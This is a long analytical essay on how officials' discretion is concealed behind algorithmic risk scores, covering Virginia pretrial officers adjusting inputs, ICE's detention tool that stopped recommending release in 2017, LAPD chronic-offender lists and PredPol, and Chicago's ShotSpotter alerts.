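Even a judge who cites every score faithfully may be relaying a decision someone else has already made. Esthappan cites 2009 research on probation by Kelly Hannah-Moffat and colleagues as evidence that staff sometimes adjust the inputs to a risk assessment until its result matches their view of the case.

Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, found the same practice among pretrial officers after interviewing 74 people involved in pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia, where every pretrial agency uses the same tool. When a defendant is close to the cut-off for a release recommendation, one officer interviewed will "go back and play with it and change it to see where it falls", adjusting the entries for employment and drug history. This usually makes no difference. When it does, the officer sometimes gives the defendant the better result,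 if that seems legitimate.

The officer may not have been entering anything false, because the definitions can be read in more than one way. In one Virginia agency, an officer told Riley that a defendant had to work 20 hours a week to count as employed, while another required at least 30, not counting odd jobs. The state's manual counts past drug treatment as a possible sign of drug abuse but does not say how far back to look. If employment and drug history can each be read in two ways, an officer may have up to four scores to choose from. Each might be defensible if the officer chose the definitions beforehand, but if the officer chooses them after seeing which recommendation they produce, the score follows the officer's opinion.

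Virginia also lets officers formally override the recommendation in up to 15% of cases, as long as they give the court a written reason. Riley counts adjusting the tool's inputs as an override too, but the judge can't see that kind. A formal override shows her that the officer and the tool disagreed, while a score based on adjusted inputs looks like any other. If she then tells the defendant that a validated tool guided her, she has no way of knowing that the officer's judgment affected the score.

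Formal overrides do not necessarily improve decisions. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* found that staff using an Ontario risk tool overrode it in 15.4% of cases, nearly always to raise the risk level, and that the changes generally made its predictions worse. Researchers could discover this because the records kept both the original and adjusted risk levels.

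Some of the officers Riley interviewed were also trying to avoid blame. One recommended against release in rape cases whatever the tool advised, and explained: "let the judge override me". The agency then could not be held responsible if the defendant was released and committed another rape. Staff at another agency were tired of prosecutors blaming them personally for the tool's advice, so the agency printed a disclaimer on its reports stating that the recommendations were automatic and did not reflect anyone's professional opinion. Officers can therefore leave responsibility with a judge who cites a score they helped to produce.

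### Whether the score takes the blame

Esthappan argues that judges who follow a score can shift accountability to the tool. Researchers ran two preregistered survey experiments in the United States to test whether this works on the public.

In the first, 2,765 people read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. Some read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that an algorithm, a probation officer or both had advised the judge, who either followed advice to grant probation or rejected advice to imprison the driver. Participants then rated how much they blamed the judge, from 1 to 10.

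The algorithm did not provide cover for the judge who followed it. Participants blamed that judge more than the judge who decided alone, by about 9% of the scale. They also blamed the judge who rejected the algorithm's advice more than the judge who decided alone, by about 6% of the scale, but the difference between following and rejecting the advice was not significant. Participants did blame the algorithm when the judge had followed it, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. Whether the advice came from a machine or a person also made no significant difference.

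These effects were small. A second experiment, with 1,423 participants, found differences in the same direction, but they were no longer statistically significant. It is therefore safer to conclude that the algorithm did not protect the judge than that it made matters worse. The second experiment also suggested that some people blamed the judge for handing over a decision the judge should have made personally, though the statistical evidence for this was fragile.

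Averages may hide differences between audiences. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, people with the most trust in experts assigned about 33% more blame than those with the least. A judge who expects to answer to people who trust experts therefore has more reason to fear being blamed for overriding the algorithm.

The experiments were also limited in that they covered only a mistaken release, not a needless detention, and the scenarios with and without advice differed somewhat in wording. They varied whether the judge followed the advice, not whether she cited it when explaining her decision. Hall was trying to satisfy a particular victim before anything had gone wrong, which is a different task from calming the public after a death. Still, the first experiment also found no effect on people's willingness to vote for the judge, so it gives elected judges little reason to expect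 that following the advice will protect them with voters.

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) compared human and AI advisers in a different setting. Participants divided responsibility between an adviser and a person who had followed the adviser's selfish advice, on a scale from 0 (all on the decision-maker) to 100 (all on the adviser). Human advisers averaged 37.8 and AI advisers 35.7, so participants held the decision-maker mainly responsible in both cases. They punished people who followed AI advice no differently from those who followed human advice. Following a machine's advice therefore seems to shift no more blame than following a person's, and perhaps slightly less.

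### An error that feels worse

A recommendation can change a judge's decisions even if the public would not blame her more for ignoring it. McLaughlin and Spiess attach an additional loss to mistakes made against advice, and the judge only has to feel that loss for it to affect her decisions. It could come from fear of an audit or public criticism, but the economists also derive it from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If the judge treats the recommendation as her reference point, a mistake made against it could hurt more even if nobody else finds out.

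We can calculate the damage in one of their examples. Suppose the judge and the algorithm each have a different piece of evidence about a defendant, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. All values are equally likely, and the two numbers are independent. Once released, the defendant will offend only if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends detention if its own number is above a half, and the judge sees this recommendation but not the number. Suppose also that wrongly jailing someone is as bad as wrongly releasing someone.

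Without the algorithm, the judge does best to detain everyone whose number on her side is above a half, and she makes 250 mistakes in 1,000 cases. The recommendation lets her halve that, as long as it affects her only as information. If mistakes made against a detention recommendation feel twice as bad to her as other mistakes, she becomes too cautious:

| In 1,000 cases | Wrongly jailed | Wrongly released | All mistakes |
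|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 125 | 125 | 250 |
| Recommendation used only as information | 63 | 63 | 125 |
| Mistakes against detention advice feel twice as bad | 87 | 45 | 132 |

(The first two figures in the middle row are each 62.5 before rounding.) The total hardly changes, but about 24 more people who would have behaved well go to jail. In this example the judge is still much better off with the algorithm than without it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in other settings, a strong enough fear of departing from the advice can make any recommendation worse than giving none.

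A judge in the bottom row could truthfully say that the recommendation decided a case, and this would not be laundering, because without the additional fear she would have released the defendant. But if she cites the recommendation as evidence of danger, she conceals that she herself judged the danger low enough for release.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that if judges are too afraid to override detention recommendations, the tool should generally issue fewer of them. It could also return "don't know" in borderline cases, so that the judge could use what she knows without having to override a recommendation. She would also have no recommendation to cite in the cases where one would have been least informative.

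### Being seen to follow a machine

People may also worry about seeming to rely too much on a machine. One of the Pennsylvania judges told Pruss that voters had elected "a judge, not a robot". In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) tested whether this worry affects decisions when only pride is at stake.

Almog recruited 220 Americans online to identify the objects in 50 blurred images. After each answer they saw an AI's suggestion and, if it differed from theirs, could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. Everyone would later join a short video call to learn whether they had won a $5 bonus. The bonus depended only on whether their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct. Half also learned that the researcher on the call would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average.

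The participants who expected a review switched in 39.5% of rounds, compared with 44% for the others. Their final answers were also less accurate (78.2%, against 80.9%), although their first answers were about as accurate as everyone else's. Almog calculates that the answers they kept in place of the AI's were right only about a quarter of the time. The participants who expected a review were also more likely to feel uncomfortable about the call (42 people out of 110, against 27).

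The effect was modest, and a brief call with a stranger is very different from a bail court. Almog expects the effect to be stronger among colleagues, who have reputations to protect, but did not test this. In an exploratory analysis, the drop in AI use came mainly from non-white participants, but each group was so small that this finding needs replication.

Almog's result is compatible with the model by McLaughlin and Spiess, in which people follow advice too closely, because the two concern different fears. Almog's participants expected someone to look at how much they relied on the AI overall, whereas a judge who overrides a detention recommendation fears one conspicuous mistake. A judge could have both fears, which would give her a reason to follow the score but mention it only when someone attacks her decision. Neither Almog's experiment nor the surveys on blame tested that combination.

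## The immigration detention tool that stopped recommending release

An agency that controls the software can change the results for everyone at once, rather than one score at a time as a pretrial officer does by adjusting a defendant's inputs. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) did this with its Risk Classification Assessment, a program that recommends whether to detain people while the government tries to deport them.

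ICE has used the program nationwide since January 2013 to assess between 350,000 and 450,000 people a year. Supporters hoped the program would reduce detention by reserving it for people who were dangerous or likely to abscond. Its rules were secret until Evans and Koulish published them in *Manipulating Risk* (2020), after years of records requests and a lawsuit. ICE's parent department had at first replied that it had no relevant records. The researchers also asked for the evidence behind the choice and weighting of the risk factors, but received none.

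### From an arrest to a recommendation

An ICE officer completes the assessment soon after an arrest, using databases and an interview. It has four parts:

1. The officer records any special vulnerability, such as a serious illness or pregnancy.
2. The program checks whether the law makes detention mandatory, for example because of certain criminal convictions.
3. It adds up points for danger to the public, mainly from the person's criminal record.
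4. It adds up points for flight risk, which originally depended on facts such as family ties, a stable address and length of residence.

The program converts each points total into a low, medium or high risk level. A separate rule turns the two levels into one of four outputs: release, detention with the option of release on bond, detention without bond, or "supervisor to determine", which makes no recommendation. The officer agrees with the output or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor then makes the final decision.

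The supervisor is the main reader of the tool's output. Evans and Koulish found that ICE does not show it to the immigration judges who can later review a detention. The Intercept reported that detainees get only a basic form stating that ICE has decided to detain them.

### The revisions before 2017

ICE could change the points for each fact, the severity it assigned to each crime, the thresholds between risk levels, or the recommendation for each pair of levels. The tool went through 19 versions between 2012 and 2016.

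In January 2014 ICE changed the scores for some offences and the thresholds, which moved some people from low to medium danger. According to Evans and Koulish, the aim was to make supervisors override the tool less often. In February 2015 ICE dropped nearly all the flight-risk factors and relied on the date of entry instead, in line with the Obama administration's new policy of focusing on recent arrivals. When a supervisor read "high flight risk", the person's only risk factor might now be that they had arrived recently.

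The recommendations also became harsher, as Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, describe. These were the usual outputs for people whose detention was not mandatory:

| Danger and flight risk | Original output | Later output |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | Release | No release recommendation after 5 June 2017 |
| Both medium | Supervisor to determine | Detention without bond, by 2015 |
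| Both high | Detention with the option of bond | Detention without bond, from February 2015 |

### The change of 5 June 2017

The Trump administration removed the tool's release recommendation. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* quotes the Department of Homeland Security as saying it wanted to align the tool with the president's executive order on border security. The order called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing people while their cases were pending. ICE spokesman Matthew Bourke said deportation officers always made the final decision.

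Bourke also said that the tool could still recommend bond. ICE's own records contradict this, at least for its New York office, where the tool last recommended bond on 13 February 2015 and did not do so in any of the next 11,185 cases.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect of the June 2017 change by comparing decisions made shortly before and after it. He used a regression discontinuity in time, which means he looked for a sudden jump on the date of the change. A gradual trend, such as officers slowly becoming stricter under a new president, would not produce one. The comparison would be misleading if the mix of people ICE arrested also changed abruptly that day, or if officers received a new instruction at the same time.

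The share of decisions that led to release, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. If that difference held for a year across at least 350,000 people, it would mean at least 17,500 more detentions, but the estimate applies only to the period around the change.

Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. Afterwards, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, and officers became only slightly more likely to disagree with those recommendations. When they did order a release, supervisors overruled them more often than before. Hausman notes that judges in criminal courts override detention recommendations much more readily, and suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence may explain the difference.

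ICE also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often and changed how it scored flight risk. Unlike Albright in Kentucky, Hausman could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from the effect of the new scores.

### Low-risk detainees in New York

The New York records allow a year-by-year comparison of the tool's outputs with the final decisions. Hausman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union until 2019, analysed them in *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), written for a lawsuit against ICE. The figures below are calculated from his tables and cover people the tool rated low on both danger and flight risk.

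| Period | People rated low on both | Tool recommended release | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 37% | 44% |
| 2014 | 331 | 71% | 35% |
| 2015 | 124 | 64% | 76% |
| 2016 | 113 | 73% | 58% |
| January to 5 June 2017 | 155 | 95% | 79% |
| 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | 322 | 0% | 96% |

In the first five months of 2017 the tool recommended release for 148 of these 155 people, but ICE released only 31 and offered bond to one, so the New York office had become much stricter before the software changed. This counts against the declaration's claim that the new recommendations "precipitated" the change in New York's decisions. It does not contradict Hausman's later study, which measured a sudden national drop on top of any earlier trend.

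In 2018 and the first nine months of 2019, the altered tool referred 206 of 233 low-risk New Yorkers to a supervisor without recommending an outcome. ICE released or offered bond to only eight of the 233, so supervisors must have chosen detention without bond for at least 198 of the 206 people referred, or 96%. News reports and court papers often described the tool as able to recommend only detention, which is accurate if referrals, its usual output for this group, do not count as recommendations.

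The Intercept reported that since 2017 the New York office had departed from the tool's output less than 1% of the time. A supervisor cannot depart from an output that leaves the choice open, so that figure does not show that the tool made the decisions. The Intercept also reported that the algorithm's rate of recommending detention without bond for low-risk people rose from 53% to 97%, but in Hausman's declaration those percentages describe ICE's final decisions.

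### Honest reports from an altered tool

ICE had removed release from the tool's possible recommendations for everyone, so officers didn't need to cue the tool, rerun it or conceal a result to avoid a recommendation to release. Even if an officer entered every fact correctly and passed on the output unchanged, the tool would never recommend release.

Each file still recorded an individual assessment, with two risk levels, an output, the officer's response and a supervisor's decision. The risk levels could differ from person to person, but ICE had decided in advance that no combination of them would lead to a release recommendation. A reader with one file, or even a complete log of outputs from after the change, could not tell whether nobody had met the criteria for release or the tool could no longer recommend it. To find out, the reader would need the tool's settings and their history, or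 enough earlier outputs to notice that the release recommendation had disappeared.

An elected government may change detention policy within the law, and a department that wants its officers to apply a new policy will naturally update their software. Hausman objects to doing so without transparency. The department acknowledged the June 2017 change only in 2018, after Reuters had reported it. The statement that officers always decide was formally correct, but it assigned responsibility to people who almost never went against a recommendation to detain, and whose supervisors increasingly overruled them when they ordered a release.

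### Did officers' preferences drive the revisions?

The changes of 2015 and 2017 followed instructions from the top, but officers lower down may also have influenced the tool. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016 and argued that officers' preferences explain how ICE revised it. Officers and supervisors disagreed with the tool more often when it rated someone low-risk than when it rated them high-risk. On this account, the administration kept adjusting the tool to reduce those disagreements, which made it harsher.

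Officers disagreed with the tool less often overall as ICE revised it, but the rate of disagreement also changed a great deal between revisions. In the year after the 2012 election, disagreement with a single version fell from 30% to a little over 15%. In the run-up to the 2016 election, disagreement rose from about 4% to almost 14%, again without a revision. A drop in disagreement after a revision is therefore weak evidence that the revision caused it. Koulish and Calvo accept that the early decline may partly reflect officers getting used to the system.

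Their claim is also about what caused the revisions, which disagreement rates alone cannot establish. The best evidence is the documents that Evans and Koulish obtained, which support the claim for the January 2014 revision. The February 2015 version followed enforcement priorities that the administration had announced three months earlier. The next major version came only in June 2017, under a new president, although disagreement had been rising before the 2016 election.

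Koulish and Evans list enforcement priorities and officers' preferences as reasons for the revisions. They also argue that officers began rejecting the tool's recommendations in February 2017 and that this led to the June change. The New York figures fit that sequence. But the president had signed his executive order in January, so both the officers and the people who revised the software may have been responding to it.

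A more direct test would compare individual offences. If officers' objections drove the 2014 revision, one would expect ICE to have raised scores mainly for the offences where supervisors had most often rejected release, and to have left scores unchanged for similar offences where supervisors had rejected it less often.

If ICE adjusted the tool to suit its users, a low override rate is weak evidence that the tool influenced their decisions. Suppose the tool recommends release in 30 of 100 cases, and supervisors override it only to detain 20 of those 30 people. If ICE changes the output for those 20 to detention, the override rate falls from 20% to zero without changing what happens to anyone. The June 2017 revision did more than match the output to existing decisions, since actual releases also fell.

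### The New York lawsuit

In February 2020 the New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a public defender organisation, sued ICE on behalf of people held without bond by its New York office. They alleged that since mid-2017 the office had followed an unannounced policy of releasing almost nobody, although the law required it to decide each case individually unless detention was mandatory.

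ICE denied having such a policy. According to Judge Hellerstein's May 2020 opinion in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, William Joyce, a deputy director of ICE's New York office, said that officers reviewed each case individually and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with criminal convictions or pending charges. This could explain many of the detentions, because fewer than 5% of the people in Hausman's data after the June 2017 change had low ratings for both danger and flight risk. But it does not explain well why ICE detained 96% of the people who had low ratings for both.

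Judge Alvin Hellerstein concluded that the plaintiffs could probably prove that the policy existed. On 31 March 2020 he barred the office from applying stricter release practices than it had used before 6 June 2017, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*.

That standard was not very demanding if it meant the practices of early 2017, when the office was already detaining 79% of low-risk people without bond. The evidence before the judge made the June change in New York look sharper than it was. It compared the period after the change, when under 2% of people were released, with an average for the previous four and a half years, when about 16% were released and another 13% could post bond. But most of the decline in release and bond had come earlier. The share of all detainees held without bond rose from 60% in 2014 to 92% in 2015, the year ICE rewrote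 the flight-risk factors and removed the bond recommendation. The number of people in the data also halved that year, so the office may have been arresting a different group.

The parties settled in March 2022. The main terms required ICE to consider release in every case, document its assessment of each person, train its officers and report regularly to the plaintiffs' lawyers (The Bronx Defenders, *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE*, 2022).

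Releases did not recover after the settlement. Newsday reported in 2025 that, from the settlement through February of that year, the office had released 0.8% of people and set bond for another 0.4%. Hellerstein found that ICE was not complying and had made no meaningful changes. Most of this period fell under President Biden, so the practice outlasted the administration that had removed the release recommendation. It also continued after officers had to write down an assessment of each person, which suggests that more paperwork does little if the outcome is already decided.

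Hellerstein ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, he also extended the monitoring by one day for every day ICE remained in breach.

### A written rule in 2025

It is unclear whether the tool can now recommend release. The New York data on its outputs stop in September 2019, and the later figures from the lawsuit cover only ICE's decisions.

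The tool probably matters less than it did, because ICE has since claimed that detention is mandatory for a much larger group. The tool recommends detention for anyone whose detention is mandatory, whatever their risk levels. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants* dates the new guidance to 8 July 2025. Under it, people who entered the country without inspection must stay in detention without a bond hearing, even if they arrived decades ago.

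By February 2026 more than 300 judges had rejected this reading of the law, according to a letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. Jayapal, 2026). MyAttorneyUSA's *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy* (2026) reports another defeat, after which the Department of Homeland Security insisted it was enforcing the law as written. In the New York case, the plaintiffs had needed a records lawsuit and years of statistics to show that a policy probably existed. The 2025 memo put the rule in writing, so judges could go straight to whether it was legal.

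## Offender lists in Los Angeles and gunshot alerts in Chicago

ICE's deportation officers could not change the tool that gave them recommendations. Analysts in the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) had more freedom, because they decided which people to score as "chronic offenders". In Chicago, officers could choose when to mention an area's past gunshot alerts as a reason for stopping someone. Each city's inspector general later searched the records to find out what the technology had contributed.

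### How the points worked

Operation LASER, an LAPD programme against gun violence, began in one of the department's 21 areas in 2011 and had reached 16 by 2018. Its Chronic Offender Program kept a list in each area of people whom officers should watch, visit or arrest. LAPD databases generated daily lists of the twelve "worst" chronic offenders, according to an article about a book by the sociologist Sarah Brayne in Life & Letters (2020), a University of Texas magazine.

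That makes it sound as though a computer picked the names. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) gives people a much larger role:

1. Analysts in each area read arrest reports, investigative reports and field interview cards, which officers fill in when they stop someone. They looked for violence or guns.
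2. They chose people for a "work-up" and checked their criminal histories.
3. They added up each person's points.
4. They put the 12 people with the most points on the area's list.
5. The area's commanding officer approved the list and assigned officers to follow up.

The department changed two of the five scoring rules in 2017.

| | Original points | Points from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | 5 |
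| On parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 for any earlier arrest with a handgun | 5 for each gun incident in the last two years |
| Violent crime | 5 for any on record | 5 for each arrest in the last two years |
| "Quality police contacts" in the last two years | 1 each | 1 each |

Even when analysts followed every step, the points ranked only people the analysts had already picked for a work-up, so someone with a worse record had no score if no analyst had pulled their file.

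The written rules also did not define a violent crime or a gang member, or specify whether possessing a gun counted as using one or how to treat arrests that prosecutors had rejected. Analysts could settle these questions in whichever way gave the score they expected, as some of Virginia's pretrial officers did with employment and drug history.

### Names first, points afterwards

The Inspector General's staff visited eight areas that had used the programme for more than two years. Five of the eight chose people through verbal or other informal referrals from officers in the field. Three areas calculated points for these people afterwards to enter them in the database, and two areas did not use the points at all.

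When people were referred before they were given points, the points could not have influenced the choice to list them. But their database entries would look like those of people an analyst had found in the arrest reports and ranked by score, so a supervisor who saw only the database could not tell them apart.

This comes close to laundering of discretion, but there is little sign that anyone meant to deceive. Area staff explained their methods openly, and the Los Angeles Inspector General found many of their reasons for adapting the programme compelling. Staff seem to have calculated the points because the database had a place for them. An officer's referral could also be better than the score, for instance if the officer knew that someone had recently started threatening neighbours. Nobody tested whether referrals were better than points at identifying dangerous people.

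The areas also differed in whom they listed and what they did next, so the same label meant different things in different parts of the city. Three areas listed people whose arrests were all for property crimes, although the programme was supposed to target violence and guns. Two did nothing further about the people on their lists, while another told patrol officers to try to contact those on its list every day.

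### What the database can and cannot show

The database listed 637 people when the LAPD suspended it in August 2018, and 112 of them had zero points. These entries are the clearest evidence in the records that officers chose some people without a score, although some of the zeros may mean only that nobody had entered the points.

The review also found that, of the 255 people whose points the database broke down by category, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime. The figure for the other 382 is unknown, so the share for the whole list could be anywhere from 18% to 78%.

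Even for those 255 people, the 44% may overstate how many had little history of violence. The Inspector General's staff calculated the number of arrests by dividing the violent-crime points by five. Under the 2017 rules, only arrests from the last two years earned points, so a person with several older arrests could appear to have none. Under the original rules, a person received five points whether they had committed one violent crime or ten. The figure still casts some doubt on the programme's claim to target the most violent people.

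To tell whether the choice came before the score, an auditor would need the dates of both and the officers' reason for selecting the person. The database did not contain this information. Staff used a checkbox to mark people as active or inactive, and could change it without recording the date. The Inspector General recommended recording the reason for each selection and the date staff added the person.

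Scores for people who were not on the list would also help. If the twelve people on an area's list regularly had fewer points than others whom analysts had passed over, something other than points must have determined who was listed. But analysts calculated points only for people they had selected for a work-up or needed to enter in the database, so the records contain no proper comparison group.

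Many of the paper records were also missing. Analysts were supposed to produce a bulletin for each chronic offender, with a photograph, an arrest history and other details. The Inspector General's staff examined 101 active cases and received no bulletin for 42 of them. The sample was not representative, because the staff had picked the people with the highest and lowest scores in each area. Newton, where the programme started, submitted four bulletins in total and said it had never distributed them. The LAPD had no rule about how long to keep bulletins, so a missing bulletin does not mean that anyone hid it.

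### Stops that add points

Brayne spent two and a half years studying the LAPD and interviewed or observed 75 people, including patrol officers, analysts and software company staff. Her fieldwork shows how officers could affect a score long before anyone calculated it.

LAPD staff told the Inspector General that a "quality police contact" meant a field interview card describing an incident with a gun. Officers described a looser rule to Brayne, under which every contact earned a point. One officer's example was a man whom police had stopped for jaywalking one day and for failing to signal the next, which earned him two points.

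Points for police contacts could change the ranking considerably. Under the original rules, a person who met all four other criteria and had two police contacts would score 22. A gang member on probation with 13 contacts would score 23 and rank higher, even with no violent crime or handgun arrest on record.

A high score could also lead to more stops, and each stop could raise the score again. An officer who thinks a man is dangerous will tend to stop him more often, and the man's rising score will then seem to confirm the officer's opinion. The officer can cue the tool through its inputs in this way even while recording every stop honestly and never thinking about the points.

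The loop was probably weak for most people on the lists. An arrest for a violent crime added five points, and most of the 255 people with itemised points had fewer than that from police contacts. But several had between 20 and 45 points from contacts, the equivalent of four to nine such arrests.

The bulletins could give officers another reason to stop someone. The approved version warned that being on the list was not enough to justify a stop or an arrest, but only nine of the 16 areas that submitted bulletins used it. One area's bulletins advised officers to stop the person or, in later versions, to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so".

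Police in the United States need *reasonable suspicion*, a lower standard than probable cause, to stop someone briefly. Purves, Davis and Gilbert, in *5 Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, discuss how a label such as "prolific offender" could turn behaviour that would not otherwise justify a search into grounds for one. The additional suspicion would come from a statistical inference, not from what the person is doing at the time. In Los Angeles, the label might instead come from an officer's informal referral, in which case the police would be treating their own earlier suspicion as new evidence.

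Purves and colleagues also describe a programme in Pasco County, Florida, where an algorithm scored people first, and analysts then reviewed the scores and decided whom to designate as prolific offenders. The algorithm gave people points for arrests and for being a suspect, and more points if they appeared in five or more crime reports, even as victims or witnesses. Because the scores came before the analysts' decisions, the analysts' discretion is easier to study, provided that the sheriff's office keeps the scores of people they did not choose.

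The Inspector General found that most people on the Los Angeles lists had few, if any, actual contacts with police through the programme. When officers tried to carry out parole or probation checks or otherwise make contact, they failed to find the person about 70% of the time. However, for about half of all the entries in the database, the Inspector General's staff could not tell whether the programme had prompted the police action.

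### Forecasts that nobody mentions

The LAPD also used PredPol software to forecast where car thefts and thefts from vehicles would happen. The software used the type, time and place of past crimes to mark 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map, and officers were supposed to visit those areas when they had no other duties.

There was some evidence that PredPol outperformed crime analysts. In an experiment covering three LAPD areas, crime was almost twice as likely to occur in the places the software selected as in those the analysts chose. Patrols in the software's locations cut expected crime by 7.4%, about twice the reduction from patrols in the analysts' locations.

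It is much harder to establish whether a forecast led to a particular stop. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, worked with Gizmodo to analyse 5.9 million PredPol forecasts made for 38 police agencies between 2018 and 2021. Only 13 of the agencies responded to requests for comment. Few of those answered when asked whether forecasts had led to particular stops, arrests or uses of force, and those that did either could not recall or denied that any arrests had resulted.

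Courts also seem not to have heard about the forecasts. The National District Attorneys Association asked a small number of its members, and none had heard of a forecast being part of a case. A national association of defence lawyers said that prosecutors do not tell its members when the software leads to charges. A defendant who does not know about a forecast cannot ask whether it influenced the officer.

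When a stop coincides with a forecast, that is weak evidence that the forecast caused the stop. In Elgin, Illinois, PredPol made 2,900 forecasts for a single housing complex over 29 months, or more than three a day. An arrest there would often fall within a forecast even if officers had ignored the software. Police arrested Jonathan King at the complex during one forecast, but the deputy chief told The Markup that the forecast was not the reason. In 2019, Los Angeles police stopped Corey Moses for smoking near a train station at the time of a forecast there. The LAPD did not say whether the forecast had led an officer to him.

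The LAPD's own data could not have settled many such cases. The Los Angeles Inspector General compared two systems that tracked the time officers spent in PredPol boxes in 2018. For the Devonshire area, the first recorded 3,877 hours and the second 901. For Harbor, the first recorded 9 and the second 373. The first system required officers to enter a code when they reached a box and close it when they left, and they could easily forget either step. The second used vehicle locations, but the two boxes where it recorded the most time in January 2019 contained police buildings. About 74% of all visits that month lasted less than a minute, so many officers had probably just driven past.

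PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called The Markup's data incomplete and partly wrong, but the company did not dispute that the forecasts were authentic. MacDonald objected to forecasts from outside contract periods, which the reporters had already excluded.

### From a loud noise to an alert

The Chicago police relied on ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that detects gunfire, run by a company now called SoundThinking. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), software flags sounds that resemble gunshots and estimates where they came from, using the time and direction of their arrival at several microphones. An employee, whom the company calls an "acoustic expert", then listens to the recording and decides whether it is gunfire. Fireworks are known to cause false alarms.

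If the employee decides that the sound is gunfire, the alert appears on police screens and phones. A police analyst reports it to the city's emergency dispatchers, who give it an event number and send officers. The police therefore act on the employee's judgment as well as the software's output.

At that moment, the reviewer usually has little reason to prefer one answer, because nobody has been accused. That may change if the company re-examines the sound for a trial. A reviewer who knows what the prosecution hopes to prove is in a similar position to a dog handler who believes that red paper marks a target.

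Lawyers for Michael Williams, the defendant in a Chicago murder case, challenged the reliability of ShotSpotter evidence. Motherboard, the technology site of Vice, reported the allegations in a defence motion in July 2021. According to the motion, the software first classified the sound as a firework, and an employee changed this to a gunshot. Months later, another employee allegedly moved the alert's location about a mile, to a place close to where a camera had recorded Williams's car. Prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence, and the case against Williams ended before a court ruled on the allegations.

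ShotSpotter denied that it had altered evidence. It said that correcting the software's first classification is a normal part of a reviewer's job, and that the location of the sound had never changed.

The company's reply on the first point is persuasive. Human review is a standard part of the system, and the reviewer who reclassified the sound that night could not have known that police would later charge Williams. A change of location months later would be far more troubling, because by then the location mattered to the prosecution, though an honest analyst could still have made it to correct an error. To judge whether the change was a correction, a court would need the original recording, the software's output and a dated log of every change that records what each reviewer knew about the case.

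### What 9.1% measures

Chicago's Inspector General examined 50,176 gunshot alerts that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers found evidence of a gun-related crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%.

The 9.1% is a share of all 50,176 alerts. Readers can easily get this denominator wrong, partly because the Inspector General's summary gives the percentage immediately after the 41,830 alerts for which the city had recorded an outcome.

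| Alerts counted | Number | Share with evidence of a gun-related crime |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts to which police responded | 50,176 | 9.1% |
| Alerts with a recorded outcome | 41,830 | 10.9% |

The 9.1% hit rate is calculated as if officers had found nothing after the 8,346 alerts without a recorded outcome. If those alerts resembled the rest, the hit rate would be 10.9%. The data also include alerts that the city had marked as duplicates, which would lower the hit rate if officers filed only one crime report for two alerts about the same shooting.

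Neither figure measures how often ShotSpotter mistakes other noises for gunfire. An alert may be right even when the police find nothing, because someone may have fired a gun and left before they arrived, without hitting anything or dropping a cartridge case that officers could find. A hit rate of about one in ten still matters to a police department deciding whether to send officers, or a court deciding what an alert justifies.

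Only 1,056 of the alerts, or 2.1%, led to a recorded stop, meaning that they shared an event number with at least one stop report. Police stopped 1,740 people in connection with these alerts and recovered at least one gun in 152 cases. The true number of stops could be higher, because officers did not always file reports under the alert's number.

### Stopping someone because of other people's gunshots

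The Inspector General's staff searched officers' written accounts for mentions of ShotSpotter to find stops they had missed when matching event numbers to alerts. They found 1,366 more stop reports whose event numbers matched no alert. They then read a random sample of 72, made up of one report per quarter from each of the 12 districts with sensors, over six quarters.

In the text of 13 of the 72 reports, the officer identified a specific alert by its correct number. In another ten reports, the officer cited the frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for the stop or for what happened during it, though no particular alert had drawn the officer's attention to the person.

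If the sample was typical of all 1,366 reports, about 190 of them cited an area's past alerts in this way. The sample was so small that the real number could easily be anywhere from about 100 to 320. The search would also have missed any officers who were influenced by an area's reputation but did not mention ShotSpotter.

In one of the ten cases, officers saw a man make an obscene gesture at them and noticed a heavy object in the front pocket of his hoodie. They wrote that they believed the object could be a gun because of the many ShotSpotter alerts and gang activity nearby. They searched him and found no weapon. In another case, officers approached a car parked too far from the kerb in an area "known for its high volume of Shot Spotter notifications". The passenger had adjusted his waistband, leaned forward and trembled. The officers patted him down, found no weapon and let him go with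 a warning about an open bottle of alcohol.

The U.S. Supreme Court has held that being in a high-crime area is not enough to justify a stop, but that officers may consider it along with other facts. An officer who sees an ambiguous movement can therefore point to the area's past gunshot alerts to make the movement appear more suspicious.

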